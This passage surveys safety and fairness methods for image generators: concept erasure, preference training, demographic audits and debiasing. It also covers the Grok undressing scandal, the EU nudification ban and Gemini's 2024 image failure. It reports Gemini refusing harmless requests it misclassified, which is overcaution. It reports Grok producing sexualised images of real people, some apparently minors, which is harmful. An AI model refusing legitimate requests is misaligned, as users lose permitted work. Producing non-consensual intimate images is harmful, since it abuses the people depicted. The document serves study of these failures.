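Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the frozen model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt c. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Later sampling with a guidance scale of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 · (−0.1 − 0.2) = −1.9, where the original model would have given 2.3, so guidance now pushes the image away from the concept.

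Concept ablation (AC) instead trains the model to treat the concept as a harmless anchor concept, so that the prompt "a painting by Van Gogh" gives the same result as "a painting". UCE computes a similar change to the layers that link words to image regions, without a training loop.

Erasure works well on a single object with ordinary prompts. In one test in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the requested object in 86% of images before erasure, 16% after ESD, and none after AdvUnlearn, which trains against hostile prompts. Both methods made images match harmless prompts slightly less well, lowering the CLIP score from 31.3 to 30.3 with ESD and 30.8 with AdvUnlearn. The same paper finds that most erasure methods do much worse against deliberate attacks, and erased content has often proved recoverable.

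For nudity, researchers usually count the exposed body regions that a detector finds. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports 1,234 such regions for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 372 after UCE and 291 after AC, reductions of 70% and 76%. The paper's own method reached 224 in a mild version and 180 in a strong one. The strong version damaged harmless images more, with an FID of 29.6 compared with 27.3. (FID measures how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real photographs, and lower is better.)

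These percentages are less exact than they look. Of the 1,234 regions, 330 were armpits, so a method could remove more than a quarter of the total without removing anything most people would call explicit. Detector thresholds also differ between papers. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) flags an image at a detector confidence of 45% or more, while *Semantic Surgery* (2025) uses a threshold of 60%, which detects less nudity in the same images.

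The choice of prompts also affects how successful concept erasure appears. If the original model draws a church for only half of the church prompts, erasure appears to succeed on the other half even if it has no effect. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) avoids this by using only prompts for which the original model drew the concept five times out of five.

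Damage to harmless images is harder to measure than removal. A CLIP score averaged over captions of everyday photographs can stay the same while the model gets worse at concepts similar to the erased one. Erasing Van Gogh's style might spoil Monet's, and erasing nudity might spoil images of swimmers or anatomical drawings. *Localized Concept Erasure* therefore measures retention of similar concepts and unrelated ones separately. *Bi-Erasing* (2025) observes that many methods either keep good image quality but erase incompletely, or erase thoroughly but produce poor images. *Semantic Surgery*, which needs no training, reports avoiding this trade-off, with near-perfect removal of nudity and an FID of 12.2 on harmless prompts, slightly better than the original model's 14.0.

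### Preference training on safe and unsafe pairs

Preference training shows the model a safe and an unsafe image for the same prompt and teaches it to favour the safe one. SafetyDPO, from 2024, applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to such pairs. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025), the pairs come from a three-step procedure:

1. A language model writes a harmful prompt on a topic such as violence, and a safe rewrite that keeps the rest of the scene. A bleeding soldier on a battlefield might become an exhausted one.
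2. An image generator draws both prompts.
3. The safe image counts as the better one and the harmful image as the worse one.

Because the two images share a scene, they differ mostly in the harmful content, so the model can learn to keep the soldier and remove the blood. Erasure gives the model no such example of what to draw instead. As with Diffusion-DPO in general, the loss can still fall while the model gets worse at both images.

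Lei and colleagues vary the preference labels by user for seven categories on which they think people reasonably differ, including violence, sexuality and shocking content. They simulated 1,000 users with different ages, religions and health conditions, and had a language model infer what each would want to avoid. If a user accepts a category and the prompt asks for it, they reverse the image pair's labels so that the harmful image is marked as preferred. A small added network then adjusts the generator to the user's profile.

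The table shows Lei and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. An image counts as unsafe when a pair of automatic detectors flags it. Sage is their set of prompts, and I2P is an older public set. SLD, included for comparison, steers sampling away from unsafe concepts without changing the model's weights.

| Method | Unsafe images, Sage | Unsafe images, I2P | Aesthetic score, harmless prompts | CLIP score, harmless prompts |
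|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5% | 38.0% | 4.30 | 33.4 |
| ESD | 51.6% | 35.6% | 4.16 | 33.0 |
| UCE | 50.4% | 39.5% | 4.10 | 32.3 |
| SafetyDPO | 43.0% | 32.6% | 4.23 | 33.3 |
| SLD, strong setting | 31.1% | 18.2% | 4.24 | 32.1 |
| Personalised, most permissive user | 25.6% | 17.5% | 4.36 | 32.0 |
| Personalised, strictest user | 20.3% | 11.9% | 4.31 | 31.5 |

Erasure barely changed the share of unsafe images, although UCE had removed 70% of exposed body regions in the other study. This is probably because erasure targets a named concept, while these prompts cover many kinds of harm and often lead to harmful images without naming the harm. SafetyDPO did better than both erasure methods but worse than SLD, which requires no training.

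On the larger SDXL, SafetyDPO lowered the share of unsafe images on Sage from 58.0% to 46.5%, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.90 to 5.37. The personalised model reached 9.6% for the strictest user, but its training data also came from Sage. A stricter model judge rated 12.4% of its images unsafe for harmful concepts it had trained on and 35.2% for concepts it had not, compared with 85.5% for the original model.

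Oddly, even in the permissive setting, for the most tolerant user, the personalised Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced half as many unsafe images on Sage as the original. Lei and colleagues attribute the higher image quality in this setting to relaxed constraints, but extra training on good images is a more plausible cause, because the original model had no such constraints to relax.

### Grok's image editing

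These experiments test images generated from text prompts, usually of people who do not exist, but the biggest public failure of an image generator so far involved altered photographs of real people. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in pictures, and Grok posted the results publicly. According to a Reuters-based report in the Sunday Times, *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026), the images showed women in tiny bikinis, in degrading poses or covered in bruises, and some showed minors in swimwear.

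The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and the first day of January. Computer Weekly reported in *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of those people appeared to be women, and 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure is rough because Google's Gemini estimated the ages. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 23,000 images sexualising children.

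On 14 January xAI announced that it had restricted image editing. It blocked users from generating pictures of people in skimpy clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", but did not name them. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when the user said the person had not consented (CNA, *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*). The company also restricted its separate Grok app at the request of the British regulator Ofcom, and later stopped British users from viewing or making pornography there.

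Regulators reacted quickly at first. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and Britain, France and Italy opened investigations. Ofcom, the British regulator, began its investigation on 12 January and could fine X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents on Grok through the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*).

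Regulators have taken much longer to reach decisions. In October 2026 Ofcom said it had gathered evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law, but it had not issued even a provisional finding. It also could not investigate the creation of images in the separate Grok app, because British law does not fully cover chatbots. The Commission's case under the Digital Services Act was still open in December. X's three annual risk reports under that law never mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

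None of the laboratory tests described above would have predicted this scandal. Whether a picture of an adult in a bikini is harmless or abusive depends on whether she agreed to it, which a detector cannot determine from the image. Even a model with nudity perfectly erased could have made most of the pictures. The tests also do not cover a service that posts its results to a large audience, or users who copy one another's requests. The scandal, in turn, reveals little about the model, because outsiders do not know what safety training Grok's generator had received, how many requests it refused or which check failed. An erasure experiment, by contrast, can compare the same prompts before and after a single change.

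### The EU ban

The European Union responded with Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December. It covers realistic images, video and audio (Ta Nea, *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»*, 2026).

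The Law Society of Ireland (2026), in *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, lists three prohibited acts in the version that negotiators agreed in May. A company may not sell a system made for nudification, it may not sell any system without reasonable safety measures against it, and nobody may use a system for it. The second rule matters most for general-purpose generators because it covers systems made for other purposes. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A developer can therefore comply without changing the model's weights, at least for a hosted service. A developer who releases open weights can rely less on such safeguards, because users can remove the filters.

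Companies that break the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep apps that generate such images off their services.

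Enforcement started slowly. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable on the day the ban took effect, UA.News reported in *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban was the best remedy, since the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce these risks. Supporters can reply that the older law covers large platforms, while many undressing tools are small websites.

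### Counting who appears

Demographic audits measure which groups an image generator depicts when the prompt doesn't specify any. The auditor repeatedly runs a neutral prompt such as "a judge", has people or a classifier label the apparent sex or skin tone of each person depicted, and compares the shares with a benchmark such as employment statistics. The labels describe only appearance, and skin tone is a poor guide to ethnicity.

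In 2023, Bloomberg journalists used Stable Diffusion to generate 300 images for each of 14 occupations and three crime-related prompts. Women made up about 3% of the judges in the images, compared with 34% of judges in the United States, so the model exaggerated a real imbalance. The same year, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues examined DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion in *Stable Bias*. The demographics of all three models' outputs correlated with those of American occupations, but marginalised groups appeared less often in the images than in the occupations themselves.

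Newer products have shown the same problem. In 2025 WIRED ran simple prompts through OpenAI's video generator Sora, ten times each. The videos showed no women as pilots and only women as flight attendants. Ten videos is a small sample, and a generator that showed women in a quarter of its pilot videos would still produce ten men in a row about 6% of the time. Chance is much less likely to explain the same pattern across several occupations.

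Like other tests of finished products, these audits cannot show what causes a skew. Researchers can test the effects of the training data and the preference training separately in the laboratory, but usually on an open model without the product's prompt rewriter.

### Changing the shares

The simplest intervention is to change the prompt, which requires no training and is easy to undo but leaves the model's underlying biases in place. In July 2022 OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would show more varied people when a prompt such as "a firefighter" did not specify race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not describe the mechanism, but users soon inferred it by requesting a person holding a sign without specifying the sign's text. Some of the signs read "black" or "female", words that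 the system had apparently added to the prompt.

Fine-tuning can change the demographic mix of the people a model depicts. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen, Du and colleagues generate a batch of images for a prompt, classify the faces and compare the shares with a chosen target. Suppose nine of ten electricians are men and the target is half. The method looks for the smallest set of changes that would meet the target, here four of the men, and trains the model to show women in those images instead. Other loss terms keep the rest of each picture similar.

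Shen and colleagues report much smaller gender and racial imbalances in images of occupations. Their method can also target unequal shares, and they trained a model to show 75% young and 25% older people. But the method depends on a face classifier, so a person whom the classifier cannot place in its categories does not count towards the target.

Ordinary preference training will not correct the demographic shares. The KL-penalised objective only reweights the base model's images by exp(r/β). If the reward is the same for male and female doctors, a base model that draws 90% of doctors as men will still do so after training. If the reward model scores the men higher by β, the share rises to 96%.

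A reward for a single image cannot ask for half of the doctors to be women, since each picture shows one doctor. The reward has to depend on the whole group. With D for the squared difference between the share of women and the target, a developer could give each image the reward

R_i = D(group without image i) − D(whole group)

In a group of eight images, six of men and two of women, with a target of half each, D is 0.0625. Removing an image of a man would lower D to 0.046, and removing an image of a woman would raise it to 0.128. Each image's reward is the change in D when it is removed, so each image of a man gets −0.017 and each image of a woman gets +0.065. GRPO would then make images of women more likely. With four men and four women, every image gets the same reward, so GRPO stops shifting the balance. Giving every image the score of the whole group would not work, because all advantages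 would then be zero.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google's chatbot Gemini began generating images of people in early February 2024. Within weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in 1943 German uniforms and of non-white American founding fathers. Google disabled the feature on 22 February, and Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure in a blog post the next day.

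Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests after misclassifying them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for football players may well want a variety of people, but one who asks for a white veterinarian, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, and Google began restoring it in August 2024 with a newer image model.

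Raghavan's word "tuning" could mean that Google had changed the weights, the prompts or both, but a simple prompt rule would be enough to cause this kind of failure. A system might add a random ethnicity and sex whenever a prompt mentions a person without specifying them. The prompt "a doctor" would then produce a plausible range of people, but "a German soldier in 1943" would produce a historically false one, because it doesn't specify ethnicity or sex either. If the system never changed prompts, it would avoid this error, but its images of doctors would remain as skewed as the training data had made them.

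A rule that looks only for missing words must treat the two prompts alike, because telling them apart requires knowledge about the German army. A list of exceptions would have to include Viking crews, medieval Malian kings and a particular football team in a particular year. A language model that rewrites prompts can handle each case separately, though it will sometimes make mistakes. Gemini would have scored well on an occupation audit, and only a test with historical prompts would have exposed the fault. Once someone has thought of such a test, a laboratory can run it on thousands of prompts before release instead of waiting for users to find the failures.

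### Which distribution is right

Some argue that generated pictures should match the real world, so that if a third of judges are women, about a third of generated judges are too. This treats the generator as a source of information and does not require its developer to decide how society ought to look. But the developer still has to choose which country's population to match, since the share of women among doctors, for example, differs greatly between countries, and a prompt in English could come from any of them. Critics add that today's figures partly reflect past exclusion, and that millions of generated pictures may help to preserve it.

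Supporters of equal shares argue that a user who types "a judge" is requesting an example rather than a statistic, and that no group should be the default. Equal shares also give children of every group someone to identify with, and they are easy to audit. The rule is simplest for men and women. For ethnicity, the result depends on how many categories the developer uses, and equal shares of five or six groups would match the population of almost no real country. Equal shares might also lead viewers to think a profession is more open than it is.

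The third position is that the right picture depends on the user. A teacher in Nairobi who wants a poster of a classroom probably expects Kenyan pupils, and an advertiser may want the customers of one city. This approach best suits the picture to its purpose, but the system has to know or guess the context. Lei and colleagues warn of a similar risk in their personalised safety settings, where guessing from demographic data can stereotype users and keep them in a visual echo chamber. They recommend that users state their preferences explicitly.

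The positions conflict less over the worst cases. If only 3% of the judges a generator draws are women, the result falls short of both equal shares and American employment figures, and few users will have asked for it. The positions diverge once the exaggeration is corrected and a developer has to choose between making a third of the judges women, to match employment, and making half of them women. Context can override either figure, and a prompt that names a historical group leaves little choice about whom to show.
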